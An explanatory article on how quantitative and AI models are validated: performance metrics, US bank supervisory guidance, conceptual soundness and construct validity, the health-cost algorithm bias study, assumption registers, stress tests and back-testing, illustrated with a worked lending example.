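# How AI models are validated: conceptual soundness, assumptions and performance in context

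## What is model validation, and how does it differ from a performance test?

Model validation is the independent examination of whether a model has sound foundations and defensible assumptions, and whether it works for its intended use and for the people it affects. A model here means a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, predictions or other outputs that people use to make decisions. Examples include the models that produce credit scores and those that hospitals use to estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant. US bank supervisors began codifying the practice of validation in 2000, and it has counterparts in medicine, public administration and AI assurance.

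Suppose a lender offers two-year personal loans and has records of several thousand past borrowers' income, debts, time in their current job, and whether they repaid. Its analysts use these records to build a model that estimates each new applicant's probability of default, meaning failure to repay. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability is 10% or higher and uses the estimate to help set the interest rate for everyone else. If the model is wrong, or the lender uses it for a purpose it doesn't suit, the lender will lose money on borrowers who looked safe and turn away people who would have repaid. Model risk is this potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model.

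### The performance test

The simplest check on such a model is a pass-fail test. Before building the model, the analysts set aside 1,000 of the past loans at random. They build the model on the rest, run it on the held-out loans, and compare its scores with what those borrowers did. They summarize the comparison as a single number, and the model goes into use if that number meets a threshold they chose in advance. They test on held-out loans because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the records used to build it, so it will look better on those records than it is.

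*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies ideas from psychological testing to machine learning, compares this kind of exercise with an intelligence test. The loans are the test items, the model is the test taker, and the score stands in for an ability that nobody observes directly. The score supports an estimate of expected error, which is the average error the model would make over an endless supply of new cases from the same population. That estimate is useful, but the population here is the lender's own past borrowers.

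Many measures could serve as the single number. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 held-out borrowers defaulted, and the model gave 130 of the 1,000 a default probability of 10% or more.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of defaulters that the model flags, which is 35 of 50, or 70%. Specificity is the share of repayers that it does not flag, which is 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who defaulted, which is 35 of 130, or 27%. So nearly three in four of the people this lender would refuse would have repaid. Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 that the model classifies correctly, is 89%, but a rule that approved every applicant would score higher, at 95%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* makes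 the same point about screening for a rare condition, where declaring everyone healthy is highly accurate but helps no patient.

These figures behave differently when conditions change. Sensitivity uses only the defaulters and specificity only the repayers, so, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains, neither moves if the only thing that changes is the ratio between the two groups. Positive predictive value moves a great deal. If 20% of applicants defaulted instead of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 140 correct flags and 80 wrong ones per 1,000, a positive predictive value of 64%. If 1% defaulted, there would be 7 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, and the value would fall to 7%. (In a real recession more than the ratio would change, since the people defaulting would probably be different sorts of borrower.)

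The 10% cut-off should depend on how bad each of the two kinds of mistake is. Suppose a lender loses $9,000 on average when a loan goes bad and earns $1,000 on average when it doesn't. Lending to someone with default probability *p* is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is greater than *p* × 9,000, which means when *p* is below 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to surgery, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A 10% cut-off for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced possible cut-offs from 5% to 40%. Quite different numbers of women would therefore be sent for advanced surgery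 depending on whose weighing of the harms set the cut-off, even though the model's estimates would be equally accurate.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, two defaulters with scores of 30% and 12% and three repayers with scores of 20%, 8% and 4% make six defaulter-repayer pairs. The model ranks every pair correctly except the defaulter at 12% and the repayer at 20%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

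AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so it can hide a serious fault. The ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors following the model would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. They also reject the idea that a model is useful once its AUC passes some threshold.

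Dividing the probabilities by 100 would destroy calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. As a crude check, the lender can add up the model's probabilities for the 1,000 held-out loans to get the expected number of defaults. If the sum is 25 and 50 borrowers defaulted, the ratio of observed to expected defaults is 2, and a lender that set interest rates from those probabilities has charged for half the losses it will suffer. The total can be right even when the probabilities are too low for risky applicants and too high for safe ones, so Van Calster and colleagues also want a plot of predicted against observed rates. They recommend only a handful of the 32 measures they reviewed, and they warn that good discrimination (ranking) and good calibration do not establish that a model is fit to guide decisions.

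### What a passing score leaves open

The lender could still have problems even if its model is well calibrated and its AUC is 0.83, above the required minimum of 0.75.

The analysts first had to label each borrower as a default or not. Suppose they counted anyone who fell 90 days behind within the first twelve months as a default. That rule would include a borrower who missed three payments after an operation and then repaid everything, but not one who paid for thirteen months and then stopped for good. The analysts used the same labels to build the model and to score the test, so a mistake in choosing the target cannot lower the score.

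The model also depends on applicants continuing to report their incomes honestly, and on a given ratio of debt to income being about as risky when interest rates are at 8% as when they are at 3%. If all the lender's records come from years of low rates, the held-out loans do too, so the test can't show what happens when rates rise.

Validation also considers where the model will be used. A lender that built its model on salaried city workers may open branches in a farming region, where many people are paid once a year, after the harvest. The AUC of 0.83 was measured on the city workers. It might hold for the farmers, but the test gives no reason to think so.

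Finally, overall specificity doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed among applicants. The model wrongly flags 95 of the 950 borrowers who repaid. If 190 of the 950 are self-employed and 60 of the 95 mistakes fall on them, the model turns away 32% of creditworthy self-employed applicants but under 5% of other creditworthy applicants. Specificity is still 90% overall, the same as if the mistakes fell evenly. The cut-off was also based only on the lender's own costs of $9,000 and $1,000, and didn't account for the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

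More testing would help with some of this. The lender can score farm borrowers once it has some, and it can break its errors down by group, but somebody has to think of doing so. Scoring against a target also can't show whether it was the right target.

### How bank supervisors codified validation

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its bulletin to bank executives and examiners, *Model Validation* (2000), described several cases in which decision makers had relied on wrong estimates or read model results too broadly, with serious consequences for their bank's reputation and profits. In many more cases, the OCC wrote, banks had escaped large losses only by luck. It set out three validation procedures: an independent review of the model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of predictions with what later happened.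 It added that models bought from vendors need checking too, even if they have survived in the market, because banks that checked them often found material errors.

The closing slides of an OCC (2006) workshop on credit models, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, described validation as "Not a 'pass-fail' test". One reason, given in the opening remarks, *Model Risk*, is that defaults are rare and tend to come in batches, so comparing predictions with outcomes has little statistical power. The invented lender already has this problem. It has only 50 defaulters, so its sensitivity of 70% has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 83%. A bank therefore needs a process that uses other kinds of evidence to make up for the weakness of any one test.

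In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, jointly issued the document that became the standard reference. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. It replaced the 2000 bulletin and, as the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) explained, widened the subject from validation to model risk management, meaning the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to identify and limit model risk.

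The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) traces model risk to two sources. One is fundamental error, which can enter anywhere from the theory to the computer code. The other is misuse, which means applying a sound model to a purpose or market it does not fit. A held-out test may well catch an error, such as the lender's software reading some monthly incomes as annual ones. But if the lender runs its personal-loan model on small businesses, the test cannot catch the misuse because every loan in it is a personal loan.

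The agencies listed three harms, all to the bank: financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to its reputation. A validator who worked from that list alone could overlook the 60 self-employed applicants unless refusing them also hurt the lender. Validating AI models outside banking therefore needs a broader definition of model risk.

The agencies divided validation into three components. One of them, evaluation of conceptual soundness, examines whether the model's purpose justifies its target, data, design and assumptions. The validator reads the developers' documentation and the evidence behind it, compares the approach with alternatives, checks that the data resemble the bank's actual customers, and changes inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change sharply. At the lender, someone should ask at this stage why default is defined as being 90 days late within twelve months.

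Ongoing monitoring starts when the model enters use. Staff verify that the data feeds and the code still work as designed, compare the outputs with those of other models, and watch for changes in products, customers or markets. They also study overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets aside the model's output. If officers override the model often, or if their overrides consistently improve on its results, the model probably needs revision.

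Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that played no part in the model's development. The Federal Reserve and OCC stated that good results on held-out data are no substitute for back-testing. The lender's 1,000 test loans, for example, were chosen at random from the same years as all the others, whereas a back-test would use loans made after the analysts had finished. Full results for a two-year loan could take up to two years, so the agencies suggested using early-warning measures in the meantime to complement the longer comparison.

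In their view, "Any single test is rarely sufficient", because each test has weaknesses and many cannot clearly separate a true hypothesis from a false one on the data available. Besides accepting or rejecting a model after validation, managers can restrict it to certain uses, rely on it less, adjust its outputs or send it back for redevelopment.

Validation also depends on who does it. The Federal Reserve and OCC's guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant critical analysis by people with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed. A reviewer at the lender whose bonus rises with the number of loans has a reason to overlook problems. One who cannot follow the code will miss some, and one whose manager is free to shelve the reports may find problems that are never fixed. As a sign of influence, the agencies proposed a record of cases in which validation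 led to changes in a model or its use. They were wary of leaving validation to a model's users, who seldom dispute a result that favours them.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the same three components and the principle of effective challenge.

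## How does a validator judge whether a model is conceptually sound?

A validator judges conceptual soundness mostly by reading and questioning, but also runs some tests. The fullest public instructions come from two US supervisors. The OCC's are in a 2021 handbook for bank examiners, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's are in a checklist for its own examiners, the FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025). Both build on SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies were replacing SR 11-7 and that the OCC was withdrawing its handbook. The new guidance covers conceptual soundness in one short paragraph, so the older documents still explain better how to do the review.

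### From purpose to evidence

The review starts with the model's written statement of purpose. At the lender, this might limit the model to scoring new applicants for personal loans. The validator compares the statement with the lender's inventory of models, which should record how staff use each one, and talks to the people who use the scores. If the collections department has started using them to decide which late payers to call first, the validator reports this as a finding, because nobody has examined whether a score meant for new applicants can rank people who are already behind. A missing or vague statement is also a finding, because it leaves the validator with nothing to judge the later choices against.

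Next the validator asks for the exact definition of the target, the reasons for it, and the definitions the developers rejected. The validator can usefully relabel the same loans under another definition. The lender's definition, 90 days behind within twelve months, gave 50 defaults in the held-out loans. If another 30 borrowers fell that far behind in the second year, the label misses 30 of the 80 borrowers who defaulted over the life of the loan. The developers might be able to defend the twelve-month window, for example by showing that late defaulters looked much like early ones when they applied. If they can't, the validator records a finding.

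The validator checks where the data came from, which years it covers, which records the developers excluded and how they filled any gaps. If the lender's analysts dropped every record without a payslip as part of routine cleaning, for example, they would remove most self-employed borrowers. The validator could detect this by comparing the share of self-employed people in the data with their share among current applicants.

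Another gap, which is harder to close, is that the lender knows what happened only to the people it approved. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same gap in hiring, where employers mostly see the job performance of people they hired. Every lender has this problem, so it isn't much of a finding unless the developers never recorded it, or they claim that their test results cover the kinds of applicant the lender has always refused.

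Each input needs a justification and a check that it measures what its name suggests. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe a flawed measure of monthly income in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up the wages paid into a claimant's account during a one-month period that began when they submitted their claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits they needed. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught this by moving the start date and checking whether the measured income stayed the same. A validator can run that test on any input that depends on an arbitrary date.

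Validators also look at the direction of each input's effect. The FDIC tells examiners to check that a model's coefficients, the weights it puts on its inputs, make intuitive sense. An odd sign can mean that something is missing. Suppose an outcome really depends on two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, with weights β₁ and β₂, and the developers of a simple linear model leave out *X*₂. Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula for the weight that *X*₁ will then receive:

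*b*₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) / Var(*X*₁)

The fraction at the end is the amount by which *X*₂ tends to rise when *X*₁ rises by one unit. Suppose each existing loan raises an applicant's probability of default by 1 percentage point, and each extra $10,000 of income lowers it by 2 points. If applicants with one more loan earn $8,000 more on average, a model without income will give existing loans a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.8, or −0.6, and so treat applicants with more loans as safer. Its predictions may be good enough on average for applicants who resemble past borrowers, but it will badly underestimate the risk of someone with many loans and a low income.

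To judge the choice of method, the validator asks which alternatives the developers tried and why they rejected them. The validator may also build a rival model on the same data and compare the two, which is called benchmarking. The lender's model has an AUC of 0.83. If a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, reaches 0.82, the developers have to justify the extra complexity of their model. The validator should also look at the applicants on whom the two models disagree most, because at least one of the models must be wrong about them. Benchmarking has a serious weakness, though, because two models built on the same bad target will tend to agree.

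Developers also adjust models by hand. A credit manager who thinks farmers are riskier than the records suggest might add 2 percentage points to each farmer's estimated probability of default, an adjustment bankers call an overlay. The OCC expected banks to document the reasons for an overlay and to report results with and without it. The validator asks who chose 2 points, on what evidence, and whether anyone checked later that it helped. If the overlay keeps growing, the model probably needs rebuilding. Pessimism alone doesn't justify an overlay. SR 11-7 warned that an extreme value from a distribution may not be conservative if the developers estimated the distribution wrongly.

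Finally, the validator examines the developmental evidence, the record of tests and reasoning behind all these choices. It should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works. A demanding way to check this is to rebuild the model from the documents alone and see whether the numbers match. Omissions matter too, because if the lender's file reports only the final version and none that failed, a reader can't tell how hard the developers looked for faults.

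Validation findings vary in severity. Under SR 11-7, a bank could use a model with significant deficiencies only under tight restrictions, if at all, until it had fixed them. The FDIC tells examiners to check that nobody has downgraded a finding so that a model can pass.

### Construct validity

The target is often the hardest item to review, because people want to predict things that nobody can observe, such as a borrower's creditworthiness or a worker's diligence. Jacobs and Wallach call an unobservable property a construct and its measurable stand-in an operationalization. Construct validity is how well the measurement captures the construct. In their view, it is always a matter of degree, and people have to support it by argument.

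The further users' claims about a model's results go beyond what was measured, the stronger the supporting argument and evidence have to be. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about tests of AI systems such as language models, but its distinction between a criterion, which can be measured directly, and a construct, which can't, applies here too. The claim that an applicant will probably fall 90 days behind within a year is about a criterion, and can be tested directly on the held-out loans. The same test gives much less support to the claim that the applicant is irresponsible with money, which is about a construct, since people also miss payments because they fall ill or lose their jobs.

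People easily mistake one kind of claim for the other. Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer who predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, treats a short predicted stay as a sign that the applicant lacks diligence, and rejects people on that basis. The prediction may be accurate, but how long people stay also depends on working conditions and what other jobs they can get.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, of which four are especially useful to a validator. Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes false arrests. Checking content validity depends mostly on subject knowledge. In this case,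 someone who understands policing has to list what the construct contains and compare the list with the measure.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct that have already been shown to be sound. Many US school districts, for example, have scored teachers by the changes in their students' test results. One teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low score even though her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents all rated her highly. A conflict like this gives the validator something specific to investigate, but it doesn't show which measure is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that a measure is sound either, because both measures may share a flaw. COMPAS scores would probably match those of any other tool that used arrests as a proxy for crimes.

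For Jacobs and Wallach, a measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should be related to the construct and that the developers did not build into the measure. This differs from accuracy on held-out data. The lender's held-out test compares scores with the lender's own definition of default. To assess predictive validity, the lender could check whether the scores also predict who later goes bankrupt or falls behind on rent.

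Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measure. Once teachers' jobs depended on test results, some taught to the test, so the results became a worse guide to how well they taught. Measurement theorists disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of validity, and Salaudeen and colleagues treat content, construct and consequential validity as separate. A validator can ask what happens when people act on the measure without settling that dispute.

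### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed how much harm a poor stand-in can do in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied models of this type to about 200 million people a year. The model calculated a score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, without using the patient's race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

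The programme was for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year.

The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later records, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. They compared the later costs and illness of patients with equal scores, measuring illness by the number of active chronic conditions and by test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

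The model predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A validator who checked calibration separately for each group would have found no sign that the model favoured white patients.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

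Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including trouble with transport or child care, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors.

An invented example shows why accuracy could not reveal the fault. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient who will cost $8,000 then has four illnesses, and a Black patient who will cost the same has five. A model that predicts both costs perfectly gives them the same score. More data or a better algorithm would bring the scores closer to the true costs but would not reduce the gap in illness. Mukundan and colleagues point out more generally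 that if two accounts of something hidden fit the recorded data equally well, more data of the same kind can't show which is right. The researchers needed a measure of health separate from the model's target.

Benchmarking against other models probably wouldn't have helped. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used models, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies used similar models. A cost target would therefore have met the standard in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) that developers' judgment be "consistent with published research and with sound industry practice". Predicting cost also made some sense, because the programmes existed partly to save money.

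Obermeyer and colleagues then tested the effect of changing the target. They built three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
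| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted chronic conditions captured about a quarter less of the total cost than the model that predicted cost, but the Black share of its top group was nearly twice as large. Doctors' discretion had done little to make up the difference. Of the patients who enrolled in the real programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

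After the researchers shared their results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include this change in a later version. The study's figures therefore describe the product before that work and are not evidence about models on sale today.

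The new targets are still proxies. A chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care will look healthier than they are. The hospital also wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and assumed they were the ones with the greatest needs. Changing the target from cost to illness doesn't test that assumption.

### Models without a theory

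A machine-learned model may have no theory to review. An economist who builds a default model by hand can explain why she expected debt to raise the risk. But nobody chose the thousands of weights in a large machine-learned model, so nobody can explain each one. The OCC acknowledged that AI models could be difficult to evaluate because "the underlying theory and logic may not be transparent". In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC say that for some models it may be more practical to use benchmarking or interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to the output.

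The objection is right about one kind of fault, where a model has a sensible target but reaches its answers through a clue that won't hold elsewhere. Reading the documentation is unlikely to expose this fault. Mukundan and colleagues cite work on X-ray models whose performance varied between hospitals, and they note that a random split can put the same misleading clue in both the training and test data.

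But benchmarking and interpretability measures are a poor substitute for the rest of the review. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) describes an AI agent acting as a conceptual-soundness analyst. It listed the inputs that contributed most to a credit model's results, judged them relevant to credit risk, and concluded that they supported the model's conceptual soundness. A similar check on the health-cost model might well have found that past spending and past diagnoses mattered most. Those are reasonable inputs for predicting cost, so the model would have passed.

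The better reply to the objection is that people still chose what the model would predict, which records it would learn from and what its users would do with the scores. A validator can ask them to defend those choices no matter how the model learned its weights. For example, people could ask whether spending is a fair measure of illness without understanding the health-cost model's formula.

Some machine-learned models withstand that questioning. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Nobody can state a theory that links each pixel to the diagnosis, but the disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs on the retina. There is therefore good biological reason to think that the photographs show whether a patient has the disease and that eye specialists' grades record this. That reasoning,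 together with the model's close agreement with those grades, supports using it to detect the disease in such photographs. A clinic would need further evidence from its own setting before basing referrals or treatment on the model.

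## How are a model's assumptions found and tested?

A model's assumptions are the things that have to be true for its outputs to be right. A validator lists them, works out which ones the output depends on most, and attaches a test or a limit on use to each. Some, like the lender's definition of default, come up when the validator reviews the developers' choices. Many others are undocumented because they seemed too obvious to write down or were software defaults. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, a model's inherent risk is higher the more assumptions it needs and the more critical they are.

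### The assumption register

The validator can build the list, often called an assumption register, by following one application from the form to the decision and asking what would make each step wrong. At the lender, an applicant types in an income, a program fills any blank fields, the model calculates a probability, and someone compares it with 10%. If the program fills a blank "time in current job" with the average, that step relies on the assumption that people who skip the question are typical. The validator is more likely to find this assumption in the code than in the documentation. Loan officers will know of others, because they see which questions applicants tend to misread.

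It helps to sort the assumptions into statistical, behavioural, data and operational ones, mainly because different people know the answers.

| Assumption at the lender | Kind | Test | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers default independently of one another | Statistical | Compare the spread of yearly default rates with the spread that independence implies | Do not use the model to set reserves |
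| Applicants report their incomes honestly | Behavioural | Check a random sample against tax records | Require proof of income for large loans |
| People who leave job history blank are typical | Data | Compare their default rate with everyone else's | Send these applications to a loan officer |
| The form's incomes reach the model as monthly figures | Operational | Recalculate a sample by hand | Block incomes outside a set range |
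| Debts are as risky at 8% interest as at 3% | Behavioural | None, if all the records come from years of low rates | Stop automatic approvals if rates pass 5% |

The last row has no test, so the limit is the only safeguard, and a person or a system must be able to act on it. "Use with caution when rates are high" would not stop anybody from doing anything. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks that when they lacked the data for a key test, they should inform senior managers of the gap and consider restricting the model or also relying on other models. The 2026 guidance suggests similar limits when an urgent business need requires using a model before its validation is finished.

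### Which assumptions matter most?

Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption, rerunning the model and recording how much the output changes. The size of the change should reflect how wrong the assumption could plausibly be. A validator who changed every assumption by 10% would be treating a figure the lender knows almost exactly as if it were as uncertain as a guess.

The ranking also depends on which output the validator examines. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans in a year, each with a 3% probability of default, so it expects 300 defaults. It also wants to know the 99.9% worst case, the default rate it should exceed only one time in a thousand.

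If 10,000 borrowers each have a 3% chance of defaulting and default independently, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17. In the worst case, about 3.5% of the loans default, which is a little over three standard deviations above the mean.

But borrowers share an economy, and a recession can push many of them into default together. A one-factor Gaussian model represents this by giving each borrower a score for financial health:

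score = √ρ × *Z* + √(1 − ρ) × ε

*Z* is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and ε is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A borrower defaults if the score falls below −1.88, which happens 3% of the time. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ. For an economy in state *z*, the share of borrowers who default is

Φ((−1.88 − √ρ × *z*) / √(1 − ρ))

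where Φ converts a number into the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. The 99.9% worst case has *z* at −3.09. With a correlation of 0.15, the expression in brackets comes to −0.74, and about 23% of borrowers default. At the lender's average loss of $9,000 on a bad loan, the worst case rises from about $3 million to about $21 million.

Both versions predict 300 defaults on average, so a check of average accuracy passes both.

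| Default probability | Correlation | Expected default rate | 99.9% worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 (independent) | 3% | 3.5% |
| 3% | 0.05 | 3% | 11% |
| 3% | 0.15 | 3% | 23% |
| 3% | 0.20 | 3% | 29% |
| 2% | 0.15 | 2% | 18% |
| 4% | 0.15 | 4% | 27% |

How high correlation should rank among the assumptions to test depends on how the lender uses the model. If the lender uses it only to set interest rates, it may be fine to consider only expected defaults, which would put correlation at the bottom of the list. If the lender also uses it to decide how much money to hold in reserve, correlation belongs near the top.

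The spread of yearly default rates can show that an assumption of independence is false. If defaults were independent, the default rate would fall between 2.7% and 3.3% in about 19 years out of 20. With a correlation of 0.15, the median year has a rate of only 2.1%, and a few very bad years bring the average up to 3%. A year at 2.1% should therefore make the validator doubt independence, but a manager may instead conclude that the borrowers are safer than anyone thought and lend more. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, when the data may not reflect stressed conditions. Estimating the correlation precisely is much harder than rejecting independence, because each year provides only one draw of *Z*, no matter how many loans the lender makes.

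Several models can also depend on the same assumption. If the lender's models for approving loans, setting reserves and planning collections all assume steady employment, they will all go wrong at the same time when employment falls. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should therefore examine the assumptions their models share as well as each model alone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a similar argument that adding more AI agents built on a common model does not reduce the risk they share.

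### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test changes several assumptions together to represent a bad situation, such as a recession. Testing them one at a time can badly understate the damage. In an average year, the lender earns $1,000 on each of 9,700 good loans and loses $9,000 on each of 300 bad ones, for a profit of $7 million. If a recession puts the economy two standard deviations below average, and the correlation is 0.15, about 11.5% of borrowers default and the lender loses $1.5 million. Suppose the lender also recovers less from each defaulter, so that it loses $11,500 on each bad loan. That change alone would cut profit by only $750,000 in an average year, but in the recession it adds about $2.9 million to the loss, bringing it to about $4.4 million.

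The two separate effects add up to a loss of about $2.3 million. If both happen together, the loss is about $4.4 million, because the extra $2,500 applies to 1,150 bad loans instead of 300. In a real recession they probably would happen together, since people who have lost their jobs have less left for a lender to recover.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works backwards to what would cause it. Suppose the lender has $5 million of capital. Each default leaves it $10,000 worse off than repayment would, so its capital runs out at 1,500 defaults, or 15% of loans. Under the one-factor model with a correlation of 0.15, the chance of this is about 0.8%. If defaults were independent, it would be practically impossible.

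The validator then asks what could cause 1,500 defaults. If one factory employs a fifth of the borrowers, its closure might be enough. The lender could therefore limit lending to employees of any one company, without having to agree on how likely the factory is to close.

Both methods depend on the model that runs the scenario. A lender can enter an interest rate of 8% into a model built on data from years when the rate was 3%, but the result will depend on a relationship that nobody has observed at 8%. The one-factor model is also an assumption. Other ways of linking defaults could match its average and correlation but produce more very bad years, so 23% is not an upper limit.

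### Models that tie on the ordinary test

Stress tests can also separate models that look equally good on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues, 2020) calls a problem underspecified when the data and the ordinary test do not distinguish between several different models.

One of their illustrations was a simple epidemic model. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and recover at a rate γ per day. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − γ, so one can estimate the difference between the two rates from early case counts, but not either rate alone. For example, β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1 fits the early growth as well as β = 0.6 with γ = 0.4. Yet the first pair implies that about 94% of people will eventually catch the disease, and the second about 58%.

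The researchers found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on corrupted images, such as pixelated ones. Copies of a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy also differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

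Later work found mixed evidence on how often this matters. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on many pairs of data sets and found that accuracy on ordinary test data usually tracked accuracy on data from a changed setting closely. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found cases in which models with better ordinary scores did worse in the changed setting. A validator can't know in advance which pattern will hold for a new model.

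The lender can ask the developers for several copies of the model trained from different random seeds and run the stress tests on all of them. It can also compare the copies' scores for the same applicants. If one copy gives someone a 7% probability of default and another gives 14%, whether that person gets a loan may depend on the random seed.

### How much can a back-test detect?

A back-test's ability to detect problems depends partly on how many forecasts it covers. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance called for comparing forecasts with outcomes at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon. At that frequency, a bank can test a one-day forecast about 250 times a year but a six-month forecast only twice without overlap.

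Even 250 tests can be too few. Suppose a trading desk's model sets a daily 99% loss limit, an amount that losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, the desk should expect 2.5 breaches. International bank supervisors have long used a rule that flags such a model if it has five or more breaches.

Now suppose the model is wrong, and its limit really covers only 98% of days. Losses then exceed the limit twice as often as they should, and the desk should expect five breaches. The binomial distribution gives the probability of *k* breaches in 250 days:

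P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding the probabilities for zero to four breaches gives about 44%. So the faulty model has a 44% chance of getting through the year without a flag. A correct model, meanwhile, has about an 11% chance of getting one.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more faulty models. More data reduces both kinds of error. Over 1,000 days, a threshold of 15 breaches would miss the same faulty model about 10% of the time and flag a correct one about 8% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the bank may have changed the model or the market may have changed. The desk could instead test a 95% limit, which should produce 12 or 13 breaches a year, although a model that is right about moderately bad days can still be wrong about the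 worst ones.

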